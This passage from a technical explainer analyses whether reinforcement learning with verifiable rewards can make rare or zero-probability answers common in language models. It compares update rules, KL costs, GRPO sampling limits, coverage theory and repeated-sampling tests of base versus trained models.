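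The equivalence is exact only for tabular policies. *Deeply AggreVaTeD* (Sun, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2017) derives a natural-gradient update for neural networks from the exponentiated-gradient step by linearising the objective in the parameters, reversing the arguments of the KL divergence, and replacing that divergence with a quadratic approximation. All three changes are accurate for small steps, but the resulting update no longer multiplies each output's probability separately.

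### The replicator equation

For a small η, exp(η · r(y)) is about 1 + η · r(y) and the rescaling constant is about 1 + η · r̄. One step therefore changes p(y) by about η · p(y) · (r(y) − r̄). In the limit of infinitely small steps, this becomes

dp(y)/dt = p(y) · (r(y) − r̄).

This is the replicator equation from evolutionary theory, where p(y) is the share of a population that belongs to type y, r(y) is the type's fitness, and r̄ is the average fitness. Types with above-average fitness spread and the others decline. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a study of RLVR with unreliable checkers, derives the equation as the small-step limit of exponentiated gradient.

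The rate of change contains p(y) as a factor because offspring come from parents of the same type. In the example, D's fitness would start 0.9 above the average, but with no parents it has no offspring. D can appear only through mutation, when a parent of one type has offspring of another, or through migration from another population. Either would require an additional term in the equation. For instance, if a small fraction μ of the population changed at random to one of the four types per unit of time, D would initially grow at a rate of μ/4, and selection could then act on it. Methods that add exploration to RL do something similar.

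Changing the fitness values cannot introduce a new type, as mutation can. A more accurate checker or a finer-grained reward changes how fast existing types spread, but the growth rate of an absent type is still zero times some number, so it stays absent.

### What happens with a different distance

Exponentiated gradient keeps D at zero because it measures distance with KL(p||pₜ). Suppose instead that each step maximises

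Σ p(y) · gₜ(y) − (1/(2η)) · Σ (p(y) − pₜ(y))².

The squared distance between two policies is always finite, so the penalty for giving probability to D is now finite. The solution is projected gradient ascent, which adds η · gₜ(y) to each probability and then moves to the nearest valid policy by subtracting the same amount from every value and setting any negative result to zero. Helmbold, Schapire, Singer and Warmuth derived both updates this way for estimating the proportions in a mixture.

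With η = 0.3, the example policy first becomes (0.38, 0.32, 0.90, 0.30). These numbers sum to 1.90, so the projection subtracts 0.225 from each, giving (0.155, 0.095, 0.675, 0.075). D has gained 0.075, the same as A and B. Both rules started from the same policy and are meant to increase the same expected reward, but only the multiplicative rule kept D at zero. Support preservation therefore comes from the update's geometry, meaning how it measures distance between policies, and not from maximising reward.

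Projected gradient ascent can also reduce an answer's probability to zero. Three more steps of the same size take the policy to (0.38, 0.32, 0, 0.30), where it is always correct and stops changing. In *Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods*, Liu, Li and Wei (2024) note that the method finds an optimal policy in a finite number of steps, a result that holds far more generally than in this example.

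This calculation assumes that the learner knows D's reward. If an on-policy learner treated the unknown gain as zero, the first step would give (0.18, 0.12, 0.70, 0), leaving D at zero. Projected gradient ascent can raise a zero probability because it adds to it instead of multiplying it, but an on-policy learner still can't discover D's reward by sampling while D has zero probability.

This method is also hard to apply to language models, because the projection needs a list of all the outputs and their probabilities, which is impossible to make for whole responses. Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2022), in *Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, say that extending the method to neural networks is an open problem because the projection is not readily differentiable.

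### The ordinary softmax policy gradient

PPO and GRPO build on the ordinary policy gradient and lack the Fisher correction of the natural one. For a tabular softmax policy, the ordinary gradient step changes the score of y by

η · p(y) · (r(y) − r̄).

The step for each output includes that output's own probability as a factor. In the example r̄ is 0.1, so with η = 0.3 the score of A rises by 0.0216 and the score of B by 0.0054. Both answers are correct, but A's score rises four times as much because A is four times as likely. The ratio of their probabilities grows from 4 to about 4.07. Exponentiated gradient would have left it at 4, and projected gradient ascent would have reduced it to 1.6.

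*Rate or Fate?* similarly describes GRPO with a perfect checker using a replicator equation, in which the effective fitness of a type is its advantage multiplied by the softmax Jacobian. For a single answer this is p(y) · (r(y) − r̄), so common correct answers have higher effective fitness than rare ones.

The differences build up over training. In the limit of small steps, the gap between exp(−score) for B and exp(−score) for A stays constant, so the whole path can be calculated. B's probability rises from 0.02 to about 0.047 while the policy is still often wrong, and then it falls. At 99 per cent accuracy, A has a probability of 0.979 and B has 0.011, whereas the tilt with the same accuracy would give A 0.792 and B 0.198. B is now rarer than in the base policy, although it is correct and training has never penalised it. If training continues indefinitely, B's probability approaches zero.

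The table compares the three rules, assuming exact gradients and no KL penalty to the base policy. The step sizes are not strictly comparable because each rule measures distance differently, but this doesn't affect the end points.

| Update | Policy after one step with η = 0.3 (A, B, C, D) | Where the policy ends up |
|---|---|---|
| Exponentiated gradient | 0.104, 0.026, 0.870, 0 | 0.80, 0.20, 0, 0 |
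| Projected gradient | 0.155, 0.095, 0.675, 0.075 | 0.38, 0.32, 0, 0.30 |
| Softmax policy gradient | 0.084, 0.021, 0.896, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |

All three end points are always correct and have the same expected reward. Like exponentiated gradient, the softmax rule keeps D at zero, because a probability of zero corresponds to a score of minus infinity, which no finite step can change. But unlike exponentiated gradient, it doesn't multiply the probabilities of all correct answers by the same factor.

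A softmax gradient step can reduce the probability of the best answer. Suppose that A has probability 0.60 and reward 0.8, B has probability 0.02 and reward 1, and C has probability 0.38 and reward 0. With η = 0.3, a softmax step lowers B from 0.0200 to 0.0198 because A's score rises much faster, while an exponentiated-gradient step raises B to 0.0231. Laroche and Tachet des Combes, following earlier work by Mei and colleagues, describe this as a "gravity well" that draws training towards common but inferior actions, and they prove that projected gradient ascent does not have this problem. Liu and colleagues find a related difference in their bounds on the progress from a single step. The bounds for the projected and natural gradients depend on the largest advantage available, while the bound for the softmax gradient depends on the largest product of an action's advantage and its probability.

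These results are for tabular policies. In a neural network, the outputs share parameters, so a step that raises A's score will usually change the scores of B and D too. Whether those scores rise or fall depends on what the network has learned, and the formulas above cannot predict it.

A softmax policy with finite scores gives every answer some probability. In *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs*, Lee and Ryu (2025) therefore treat RL with a softmax output as a search among policies that give every answer some probability. They show that when rewards are never negative, such policies can come arbitrarily close to the best possible value. For a language model, the practical case is therefore an extremely rare answer rather than one with zero probability.

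Suppose D starts with a probability of one in a million instead of zero, taken from C, and each method uses exact gradients with η = 0.3. One projected-gradient step still raises D to about 0.075. Exponentiated gradient multiplies it by about 1.30, which leaves it at roughly one in a million. The softmax policy gradient multiplies it by about 1.02, and nearly all of that increase comes from rescaling after C's score falls, so an equally rare wrong answer would grow by almost exactly the same factor.

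## What does it cost to make a rare answer common?

The theorem rules out raising an answer's probability from zero, but it doesn't limit how far training can raise a probability of one in a million. Making such a rare answer common requires a KL divergence from the base policy that grows with the logarithm of the answer's rarity. Training also has to sample the answer before it can reward it, and the number of samples needed grows in direct proportion to the rarity.

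### The price in KL divergence

Let c be the base policy's total probability of a correct answer and p the probability under the new policy. The smallest KL divergence that achieves this change is

p · log(p/c) + (1 − p) · log((1 − p)/(1 − c)).

This follows from splitting KL(π||q) into three parts. The first is the expression above. The other two measure how far the new policy changes the proportions among the correct answers and among the incorrect ones. They are never negative, and both are zero if the policy leaves those proportions unchanged. The exponential tilt does this when the reward is 0 or 1, so its KL is exactly the minimum.

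Raising an answer's probability from one in a million to one half gives a KL divergence from the base policy of 0.5 · log(500,000) − 0.5 · log 2, or about 6.2 nats. The tilt has to multiply the odds by a million, so exp(1/β) = 10⁶ and β is about 0.072. At this β, the KL penalty is about 0.45 and the expected reward is 0.5. The tilted policy's net score is therefore about 0.05, which is still higher than the base policy's.

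The table compares this price with the cost of finding the answer by sampling from the base policy.

| Base probability | KL needed to reach one half | β at which the tilt reaches it | Average samples to the first success | Chance that a group of 16 contains a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.6 | 0.22 | 100 | 0.15 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.9 | 0.11 | 10,000 | 0.0016 |
| 1 in a million | 6.2 | 0.072 | 1 million | 0.000016 |
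| 1 in a billion | 9.7 | 0.048 | 1 billion | 0.000000016 |

Each time the answer becomes a thousand times rarer, the KL divergence needed to raise its probability to one half grows by about 3.5 nats, while the number of samples needed to find it grows a thousandfold. A tilt with β of about 0.0009 would raise even the 100-token response, which has a probability of 1 in 10⁴⁷⁰, to one half with a KL divergence of about 540 nats, although no practical amount of sampling would find it.

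### Penalties in real training runs

With β = 0.1, a plain reward of 0 or 1 would raise the probability of a one-in-a-million answer only to 0.022. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* reports a GRPO run with this β, but GRPO weakens the KL penalty relative to the reward by dividing rewards by their standard deviation. At success probability p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), which is never more than 0.5, so the division at least doubles the reward gap between a correct and an incorrect response.

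The paper derives the success probability after each ideal round of GRPO from the probability p before it:

p′ = 1 / (1 + ((1 − c)/c) · exp(−1/(β · √(p(1 − p) + ε)))),

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. It proves that any fixed point of this recursion lies above c, and calls the effect success amplification. The amplification can be enormous. The right-hand side is smallest when p is one half, and for c = 0.000001 and β = 0.1 its value there is about 0.998. So every ideal round would leave the one-in-a-million answer with a probability of at least 99.8 per cent.

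The recursion assumes exact averages and a policy that reaches the optimum in every round. With exact averages, a correct answer with a probability of one in a million has an advantage of about 1,000 if ε is negligible. In a sampled group of 16 with one correct response, the advantage is √15, or about 3.9. Nearly every such sample of 16 contains no correct response.

In the actual run, a Qwen model with half a billion parameters was trained on GSM8K, which consists of grade-school mathematics problems, with a group size of 16. Its average success rate on the test questions rose from 21 to 37.5 per cent. The penalty cannot explain why the rate rose no further, because at this β the recursion would raise the success rate to nearly 100 per cent on any question where the base rate was above one in a million. The cause must be sampling, optimisation or how well the training generalised to the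 test questions.

Training changed little on questions where the base model's measured success rate was zero. The paper presents this as confirmation of its theory, but the result fits a shortage of useful training signal better than a true success rate of exactly zero. Each rate was measured from only 50 samples, and 50 failures are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true rate of up to about 6 per cent. The recursion predicts that training leads to near-certain success for any true rate above one in a million.

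Wu and colleagues list several recipes that omit the KL penalty, including DAPO, an open-source RL system, and DeepCoder, an open programming model. One penalised run and a few unpenalised ones are a small sample, but none of them has a penalty that would rule out raising an answer's probability from one in a million to one half.

### Groups that teach nothing

Sampling is a much tighter limit. If an answer appears once in a million responses on average, a group of 16 has a 0.000016 probability of containing it, so a run would need about 62,500 groups on the same prompt to expect one success. A run that samples 1,000 groups on that prompt has about a 1.6 per cent chance of producing one.

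GRPO learns nothing from a group whose responses all receive the same reward, because every response then has an advantage of zero. The update multiplies the gradient of each response's log-probability by its advantage, so these terms are all zero, and any KL penalty only pulls the policy back towards the reference. The prompt's success rate can then rise only through training on other prompts, which updates the same parameters.

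Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, give the probability that a group of N responses contains both successes and failures, and so carries a signal:

1 − pᴺ − (1 − p)ᴺ.

A signal does not guarantee that a particular rare answer benefits from it. Suppose that a rare correct answer has probability τ, within a total success probability of p. The chance that a group carries a signal and still misses this answer is

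(1 − τ)ᴺ − (p − τ)ᴺ − (1 − p)ᴺ.

In the example with four answers, B has probability 0.02 and the total success probability is 0.10. The chance that a group changes the policy without containing B is 14 per cent with two responses per group, 42 per cent with eight and 54 per cent with 16. It then falls to 27 per cent with 64 and below 1 per cent with 256. Very small groups rarely change the policy, and very large ones usually include B. Groups of intermediate size often reinforce A alone, and B then loses probability because the probabilities must sum to 1.

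Plyusov and colleagues tested this in a simulation with 128,000 possible actions, of which 10,000 were correct. The total probability of the correct actions rose at every group size. At intermediate group sizes, however, the correct actions that became less likely had held most of the initial total. At a group size of 131,072, such actions had held very little of it. The range of harmful group sizes depends on the starting distribution, so the simulation doesn't predict which size would be worst for a language model.

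### A bound that stops binding

The July 2025 version of *The Invisible Leash?* tries to turn a small KL divergence into a limit on rare answers. Its Theorem 2.5 considers one update that mixes a tilted policy with a separate exploration distribution, which has weight γ. If the policy before the update is within a KL divergence of δ from q, and q gives an answer a probability of at most τ, then the updated policy gives that answer at most

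γ + (1 − γ) · exp(1/β) · (τ + √(2δ)).

Wu and colleagues conclude that the probability outside the effective support stays negligible unless γ or τ is large. They argue that, in practice, RLVR keeps δ small and the tilt mild. The paper's β is the inverse of the one used here.

The bound is vacuous at the KL values in the table. With δ = 6.2, √(2δ) is about 3.5, and a probability can never exceed 1. The bound is vacuous for every β once δ reaches 0.5. Because of the factor exp(1/β), it is informative only when δ is below 0.0092 for β = 0.5, and below about one in a billion for β = 0.1.

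The weakness comes from Pinsker's inequality, which the proof uses to turn the KL divergence into a difference between probabilities. The inequality gives the same limit on that difference, √(2δ), however rare the answer is. For δ = 0.005, this would let a one-in-a-million answer reach a probability of 0.1, whereas the formula for the minimum KL divergence needed to raise an answer's probability gives a maximum of about 0.0009.

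So a KL budget does limit rare answers, but it does so through the logarithm of their rarity. A useful general form is

p ≤ (δ + log 2) / log(1/c).

With a KL budget of 6.2 nats, the probability of a one-in-a-million answer can rise to at most one half. The same budget limits the response with a probability of 1 in 10⁴⁷⁰ to a probability of about 0.6 per cent, an increase by a factor of more than 10⁴⁶⁷.

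### How long learning takes with exact gradients

If the learner knows every reward and computes exact gradients, it does not need to sample, and the update rule determines how quickly a rare answer becomes common. For example, suppose a tabular softmax policy has a step size of 1 and two answers, a correct one that starts with probability 0.0001 and an incorrect one. In the limit of smooth updates, we can calculate how long the correct answer takes to reach a probability of one half.

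The natural policy gradient raises the log-odds of the correct answer by 1 per unit of time, whatever its probability. The log-odds start at about −9.2 and must reach 0, so learning takes about 9 units.

The ordinary softmax gradient raises the log-odds by 2p(1 − p) per unit of time, where p is the answer's current probability. At a starting probability of 0.0001, this rate is only 0.0002, and the answer takes about 5,000 units to reach a probability of one half. Nearly all of that time passes while the answer is still rare. From a starting probability of one in a million, the natural gradient takes about 14 units and the ordinary gradient about 500,000.

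GRPO falls in between if it can divide by the exact standard deviation. That division raises the rate to 2√(p(1 − p)), so p takes about 100 units of time to rise from 0.0001 to one half.

These comparisons favour the natural gradient partly because they ignore the sampling needed to find the correct answer. The factor p that slows the ordinary gradient is also the probability of sampling that answer. Suppose a learner draws one response per step, gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and applies the ordinary gradient with a step size of 1. Its first success takes 10,000 draws on average. That success multiplies the odds of the correct answer by about 7.4, so the next takes about 1,350 more draws, and the answer's probability passes one half after about 11,600 draws in total. A natural-gradient learner that relies on the same samples would also need 10,000 draws on average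 for its first success, so it could not come close to 9 steps.

### The base-model barrier

The calculations so far treat each prompt separately. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu analyse a model that can apply what it learns from one prompt to another, and they still find that the amount of training needed to make a rare answer common depends on how often the base model succeeds.

Their model writes a response of N tokens, choosing each from k options. A fixed function turns the prompt, the tokens so far and a candidate next token into a list of numbers, called features. The model scores each candidate with a weighted sum of its features, using learned weights, then applies softmax to turn the scores into probabilities. Real language models also end with such a step, but they learn the features too. Each prompt has exactly one correct response. The analysis assumes that some set of weights scores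 the correct next token above every alternative by a margin of at least γ when all earlier tokens are correct.

Training uses a simple policy gradient. The weights change to make a sampled response more likely when it is correct, and they don't change when it is wrong. The base model generates the samples, but the weights being trained can start at zero. This simplifies the proof but differs from ordinary fine-tuning, which starts from the base model's weights.

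Suppose that the base model gives the correct response a probability of α. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, a variant of this method raises the probability to 1 − ε with

(1/α + 1/ε) / γ²

reward queries, where a query is one check of one response. The term 1/α is the familiar waiting time for a success. For γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the formula gives about a million queries when α is one in 10,000, and about 100 million when α is one in a million.

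If the base model does no better than guessing, α is k⁻ᴺ and the amount of training needed grows exponentially with the length of the response. Such a response is outside the base model's support as Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu define it.

A model's average error depends on many prompts, some easier for it than others. The paper defines the likelihood quantile to account for this. If prompts are ranked by how likely the model is to answer them correctly, the quantile for an error level ε is roughly the probability of a correct response on the prompt at fraction ε from the bottom. Suppose a base model gives the correct response a probability of 0.01 on 95 per cent of prompts and 10⁻¹² on the other 5 per cent. Its likelihood quantile is 0.01 at an error level of 10 per cent, and 10⁻¹² at an error level of 1 per cent. Training can reach 10 per cent error after a modest number of queries. To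 reach 1 per cent, it must solve some of the hard prompts, and the formula's 1/α becomes a trillion, or kᴺ if that is smaller.

The upper limit of kᴺ applies because the method draws half of its exploratory samples uniformly at random. Random guessing will eventually find any response, but kᴺ is too large for the guarantee to be useful for long responses.

The paper also proves that, for some base models and tasks, every learner that receives only the reward for finished responses needs about as many queries as the method above. Replacing the policy gradient with another such algorithm would therefore not remove the barrier. Changing the pre-training method does not remove it in the worst case either. Standard training on n labelled examples reaches an error of about 1/(γ²n), and in the worst case no training method with substantially fewer than 1/(γ²ε) examples can raise the likelihood quantile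 at error level ε above random guessing. RL then needs exponentially many queries to improve substantially on the base model's error.

These lower bounds show that hard cases exist, but not that a typical mathematics problem is one of them. The bound for reward queries also requires a margin smaller than 1/N.

In a synthetic experiment with 128 tokens and 32 options per token, the prompts clustered around 32 centres. After pre-training, the model's probability of a correct response was below 10⁻¹² at four of the centres. Policy-gradient training with rewards for finished responses ran for 4,000 steps with 1,024 samples per step, and none of the four improved. The model was unlikely to find a correct response there by sampling, because only about half a million samples fell near the four centres and one success would take more than a trillion on average. It is more informative that progress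 on the other centres did not help either, even though all the centres shared the same weights.

The evidence from real models is weaker. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also compared Qwen3-8B with its base version on 500 mathematics problems and found that, below some error level, both had an estimated likelihood quantile of zero. They interpret this as a failure to extend the base model's support. But with 64 samples per problem, an estimate of zero is compatible with a success rate above 4 per cent.

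### Rewards for each token

With a process reward, which checks the response after each token, the learner no longer needs exponentially many samples. It first tries a complete response from the current policy. If that fails, it builds one token by token, drawing candidates for each position until one passes the check and then moving to the next. It then trains on the resulting response.

The relevant property of the base model is now its probability of giving the next correct token when all the earlier ones are correct, at the position where this probability is lowest. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu define a token-level likelihood quantile from it. Even a base model that guesses uniformly has a value of 1/k, regardless of the response's length. In the worst case the number of reward queries is about

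(Nk + 1/ε) / γ²,

again up to logarithmic factors, compared with (kᴺ + 1/ε)/γ² for rewards on finished responses.

A response can be very rare even when every step in it is common. A model that gives each correct token a probability of 0.9 produces a correct 128-token response about once in 720,000 attempts. With a reward after every token, it can find the correct tokens one at a time, in about 142 draws. In the synthetic experiment, process rewards raised the average success probability at the four centres where rewards for finished responses had failed.

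The result depends on a reward that scores every partial response correctly. For a mathematical proof or a long program, such a reward may be as hard to obtain as the answer, and Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu leave open how to learn one efficiently. If a response also requires a token that the base model almost never produces, a token-level reward helps only if the learner draws that token from another source, such as uniform guessing.

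### Coverage

Other theoretical work describes this dependence on the base model in terms of coverage, which is how much probability the base model gives to the responses a better policy would use. In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) define a coverage coefficient as the largest ratio of a response's probability under the best KL-regularised policy to its probability under the base policy. When the tilt raises an answer's probability from one in a million to one half, the coefficient is 500,000.

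They separate two costs that ordinary RL incurs together, drawing responses and obtaining rewards for them. Rewards can be expensive, for instance when a person has to judge each response. An algorithm that deliberately seeks out informative responses can learn from a number of rewards that does not depend on coverage. But in their framework, where a learner can find responses only by sampling from the base policy or policies derived from it, the number of draws must be at least of the order of

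min(coverage coefficient, exp(R/β)),

where R is the largest reward. The bound applies to every algorithm in the framework that doesn't query the reward of a large share of all possible responses.

In the proof, only one of many responses is good, and the learner has to find it. It can draw from the base policy until that response appears, which takes about as many draws as the coverage coefficient. It can also search for a setting of the policy's weights that makes the response likely, but the number of possible settings grows exponentially with the number of weights, so with enough weights this method also takes a lot of computation.

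*Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (Yuan and Xie, 2026) describes this result as a strict "discovery" bottleneck that makes truly novel solutions computationally intractable. That description is somewhat stronger than the theorem, which concerns the worst case for policies with fixed features. The theorem's formal statement also has the weaker term exp(1/(2β)) for a maximum reward of 1. At β = 0.072 this term is about 1,000, but the answer in the example takes a million draws to find. The theorem shows how the required computation grows as the penalty weakens, but not how much a particular run will need.

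Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that needs few rewards but still has to draw the rare response, so its number of draws grows with the coverage coefficient, as the lower bound requires. It draws many pairs of responses from the base policy and collects rewards only for pairs whose features differ enough from those already seen. It then fits a reward model and uses it to decide which further base-policy samples to keep. If the best policy can also be written as a token-by-token model of the same simple kind, exploring at each step replaces the coverage coefficient with a token-level one, much as process rewards do in the analysis above.

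The coverage coefficient depends on the single worst response, so one answer the model rarely gives can make it huge. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a finer measure, the coverage profile. For a target policy π and a model q, this is the probability that a response drawn from π is at least N times as likely under π as under q. The paper proves that when Best-of-N sampling draws a number of responses proportional to N and keeps the one with the highest reward, its shortfall from the target policy is about the size of the coverage profile at N. Good coverage is therefore both necessary and sufficient for Best-of-N to succeed.

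The paper also links coverage to KL divergence. For N of at least e, the coverage profile is at most

KL(π||q) / (log N − 1).

The example comes close to this bound. If π gives the one-in-a-million answer half the time, the divergence is 6.2 nats and the coverage profile at N = 500,000 is 0.5, while the bound is 0.51. Solving the bound for N shows that the number of samples needed for a shortfall of ε grows like exp(KL/ε), so a modest divergence can correspond to a very large number of samples.

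For long responses, the bound can greatly overestimate the number of samples needed. The divergence between two policies usually grows with length, so the number of samples given by the formula grows exponentially. When Chen and colleagues trained models on a graph-reasoning task, the KL divergence from the data grew in proportion to length, but the coverage profile at the end of training did not. During training, the divergence kept falling while coverage sometimes got worse, and for large N, coverage predicted success better than divergence did. A base model's average prediction error is thus an unreliable guide to which rare answers it can produce. These results concern sampling from a fixed model, and Chen and colleagues say that the role of coverage in methods such as GRPO is less well understood.

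## What do repeated-sampling tests of trained models show?

RLVR nearly always raises a model's accuracy on the first attempt. But when researchers sample hundreds or thousands of responses per question, the trained model often fails on some questions that its base model eventually solves. The number of such questions depends on the training recipe, the question set and the number of samples.

### Base models that catch up

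Yue and colleagues mostly compared RLVR models published by other groups with the models they were trained from. They tested Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion on six mathematics benchmarks, from grade-school problems to the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). They also tested two programming models and one that answers mathematical questions about images. Both models in each pair got the same prompt, without worked examples. For mathematics they mostly drew 128 responses per question on the larger benchmarks and 1,024 on the two smallest.

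The base models overtook the trained ones after tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, trained models from the Oat-Zero and DAPO projects started nearly 30 points ahead of their base models but fell behind as the number of attempts grew. *DeepSeekMath* had reported a similar pattern a year earlier for a single model on two benchmarks.

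A controlled run shows how the gap develops. Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems, using eight responses per prompt and no KL penalty. The table gives the percentage of questions solved in one attempt and within 256 attempts.

| Training steps | Training questions | New questions of the same kind | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 / 67.2 | 10.2 / 69.1 | 34.5 / 96.2 |
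| 150 | 26.1 / 66.3 | 25.1 / 68.3 | 74.4 / 97.2 |
| 300 | 33.6 / 65.3 | 27.1 / 66.6 | 75.4 / 96.0 |
| 450 | 42.5 / 64.3 | 28.3 / 63.9 | 76.3 / 95.4 |

After 150 steps, the model's accuracy at 256 attempts had fallen by less than one point, and on MATH500, an easier benchmark, it had risen by one. The next 300 steps raised first-attempt accuracy on new questions by 3 points but lowered accuracy at 256 attempts by more than 4. The choice of algorithm also matters at this scale. In a comparison of six algorithms, all six ended slightly above the base model on MATH500 at 256 attempts, and three matched or slightly exceeded it on the new competition problems. So trained models do not always fall behind the base model at 256 attempts, even in the paper best known for the claim that they fall behind.

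Yue and colleagues also listed which questions each model solved. Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 questions, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model missed. They call the questions solved by the trained model an approximate subset of those solved by the base model. This fits their view that RLVR mostly makes existing abilities more reliable, although which questions count as solved depends on how many samples each model gets.

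Their other evidence for this view is that, on two AIME problems, the base model gave the trained model's responses about the same average probability per token as it gave the likelier of its own responses. Two problems is a very small sample, and an average over a thousand tokens can hide one or two decisive tokens that the base model almost never produces.

### Lucky guesses

Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Someone who guessed at random would have a 64 per cent chance of being right at least once in 1,024 guesses and a 99.97 per cent chance in 8,192. A model whose wrong answers vary can therefore reach a higher pass@k by chance than one that keeps repeating the same wrong answer.

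Yue and colleagues checked for this in two ways. First, they asked Qwen2.5-7B to answer the AIME questions without any reasoning and removed those it got right at least once but in fewer than 5 per cent of attempts. The base model still overtook the trained one on the 18 of 30 questions that remained. Second, they read the reasoning behind each model's correct answers to the hardest questions it had solved, those with a success rate below 5 per cent.

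| Benchmark | Hard questions the base model solved | With sound reasoning at least once | Hard questions the trained model solved | With sound reasoning at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 25 | 24 | 25 | 23 |
| AIME 2024, filtered | 7 | 5 (one more was unclear) | 6 | 4 |
| Visual mathematics | 8 | 7 | 8 | 7 |

The base models can clearly reason their way to some answers they rarely give. The check provides weaker support for the comparison between the models, because only one hard AIME question separates them once lucky guesses are excluded.

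The base models overtook the trained ones on programming too, which is better evidence because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. Wu and colleagues also describe a rebuttal by Wen and colleagues, who count a response as correct only if both its reasoning and its final answer are correct. RLVR looks better by that measure.

### Prolonged training

The main counterclaim, from ProRL as summarised by Wu and colleagues, is that base models overtake trained ones only in specialised fields where the base model was already well trained. ProRL starts from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1 and runs GRPO for a long time, with several additions meant to keep the model exploring, including looser clipping, a KL penalty and periodic resets of the reference policy.

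*The Invisible Leash?* contains the most detailed test of this claim, and four of its authors also worked on ProRL. Pass@k shows only the net difference between the base and trained models, so Wu's group compared them question by question. They counted a question as gained if only the trained model solved it and as lost if only the base model did. For most pairs of models, they drew 4,096 or 8,192 responses to each mathematics question and 1,024 or 2,048 to each of the other questions, which covered science, programming, logic, language and factual recall.

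| Trained model | Parameters | Both solve | Gained | Lost | Neither solves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL, version 1 | 1.5 billion | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL, version 2 | 1.5 billion | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron | 7 billion | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 7 billion | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron | 14 billion | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 14 billion | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
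| OLMo 2 (mathematics only, 256 samples) | 1 billion | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |
| Open Vision Reasoner (visual mathematics) | 7 billion | 781 | 3 | 4 | 516 |

Losses exceed gains in every row. For the second version of ProRL the ratio is about 3.6 to 1.

The raw counts show more losses than gains, however, because the base model had already solved three quarters of the questions, which left far more questions to lose than to gain. ProRL's second version lost 6.8 per cent of the questions its base model had solved and gained 5.7 per cent of those it had not. In mathematics alone, it lost 4.4 per cent of the solved questions and gained 6.6 per cent of the unsolved ones. OLMo's rates are almost equal, at about 12 per cent each. The trained models solve fewer questions in total, but these rates do not suggest that training is much better at removing rare successes than at creating them.

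Wu and colleagues also tested the first version of ProRL on Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles. They chose tasks that the ProRL work had described as hard for the base model. The table shows selected results as percentages of questions solved.

| Task | Base, 1 attempt | ProRL, 1 attempt | Largest number of attempts | Base | ProRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring, hard | 12 | 96 | 2,048 | 100 | 100 |
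| Dice probabilities | 0 | 18 | 8,192 | 100 | 100 |
| Graph colouring, 20 vertices | 0 | 88 | 4,096 | 90 | 100 |
| Boxnet (planning) | 2 | 10 | 16,384 | 35 | 49 |
| ARC 1D (patterns in rows of digits) | 1 | 4 | 2,048 | 57 | 68 |
| Leg counting | 4 | 28 | 1,024 | 40 | 30 |
| Family relationships | 14 | 84 | 1,024 | 100 | 88 |
| Power function | 47 | 62 | 1,024 | 100 | 90 |

The base model solved none of the dice problems within four attempts, so anyone who stopped testing there would have concluded that the trained model had a new ability. ProRL stayed ahead of the base model on three tasks at every number of attempts tested. On graph colouring with 20 vertices, the base model was still catching up quickly, and its score rose from 41 to 90 per cent between 1,024 and 4,096 attempts. Boxnet is the best case for ProRL, because its lead there grew from 7 points at one attempt to 15 at 16,384.

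Part of ProRL's advantage on these puzzles comes from answer format. ProRL had trained on Reasoning Gym data and usually wrote answers in the format the checker required, whereas the base model would put spaces inside a string or write a fraction in a different notation. Wu's group clarified the instructions and changed the checker to accept such variants before making these measurements, so format should account for less of ProRL's lead here than in the original ProRL work.

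In the leg-counting task, the trained model solved 30 per cent of the problems within two attempts and no more in the next 1,022. The base model's score kept rising slowly with more attempts. Some of that rise may come from guessing, since the answer is a single number. Guessing may also affect results on the family-relationships task, where the answer is one of a limited set of words.

On AIME 2024, with 8,192 attempts per question, the base model solved 93.3 per cent of the questions and the first version of ProRL solved 83.3 per cent. This is the best-known result from this work, but also the one that guessing could most easily affect. The gap is three questions out of 30, and random guessing would solve nearly every question with that many attempts. The Minerva result is more convincing, because the same trained model failed to solve 22 of the 195 questions that its base model had solved,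 and solved no new ones. On one version of LiveCodeBench, it failed to solve 21 programming problems that the base model had solved, and solved 10 that the base model had not.

### What zero successes establish

If a model's true success probability on a question is s, it fails n independent attempts with probability (1 − s)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for s gives the largest success probability that is still compatible with n failures at 95 per cent confidence,

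1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is roughly 3/n.

| Attempts, all failures | Upper bound on the success probability |
|---|---|
| 256 | 0.012 |
| 1,024 | 0.0029 |
| 2,048 | 0.0015 |
| 8,192 | 0.00037 |
| 16,384 | 0.00018 |

The base model's success probability on a gained question is therefore probably below the bound, but it could be one in 3,000 or one in a trillion. Sampling somewhat longer would probably have produced a correct response only in the first case. Likewise, a lost question does not show that training reduced the success probability to zero.

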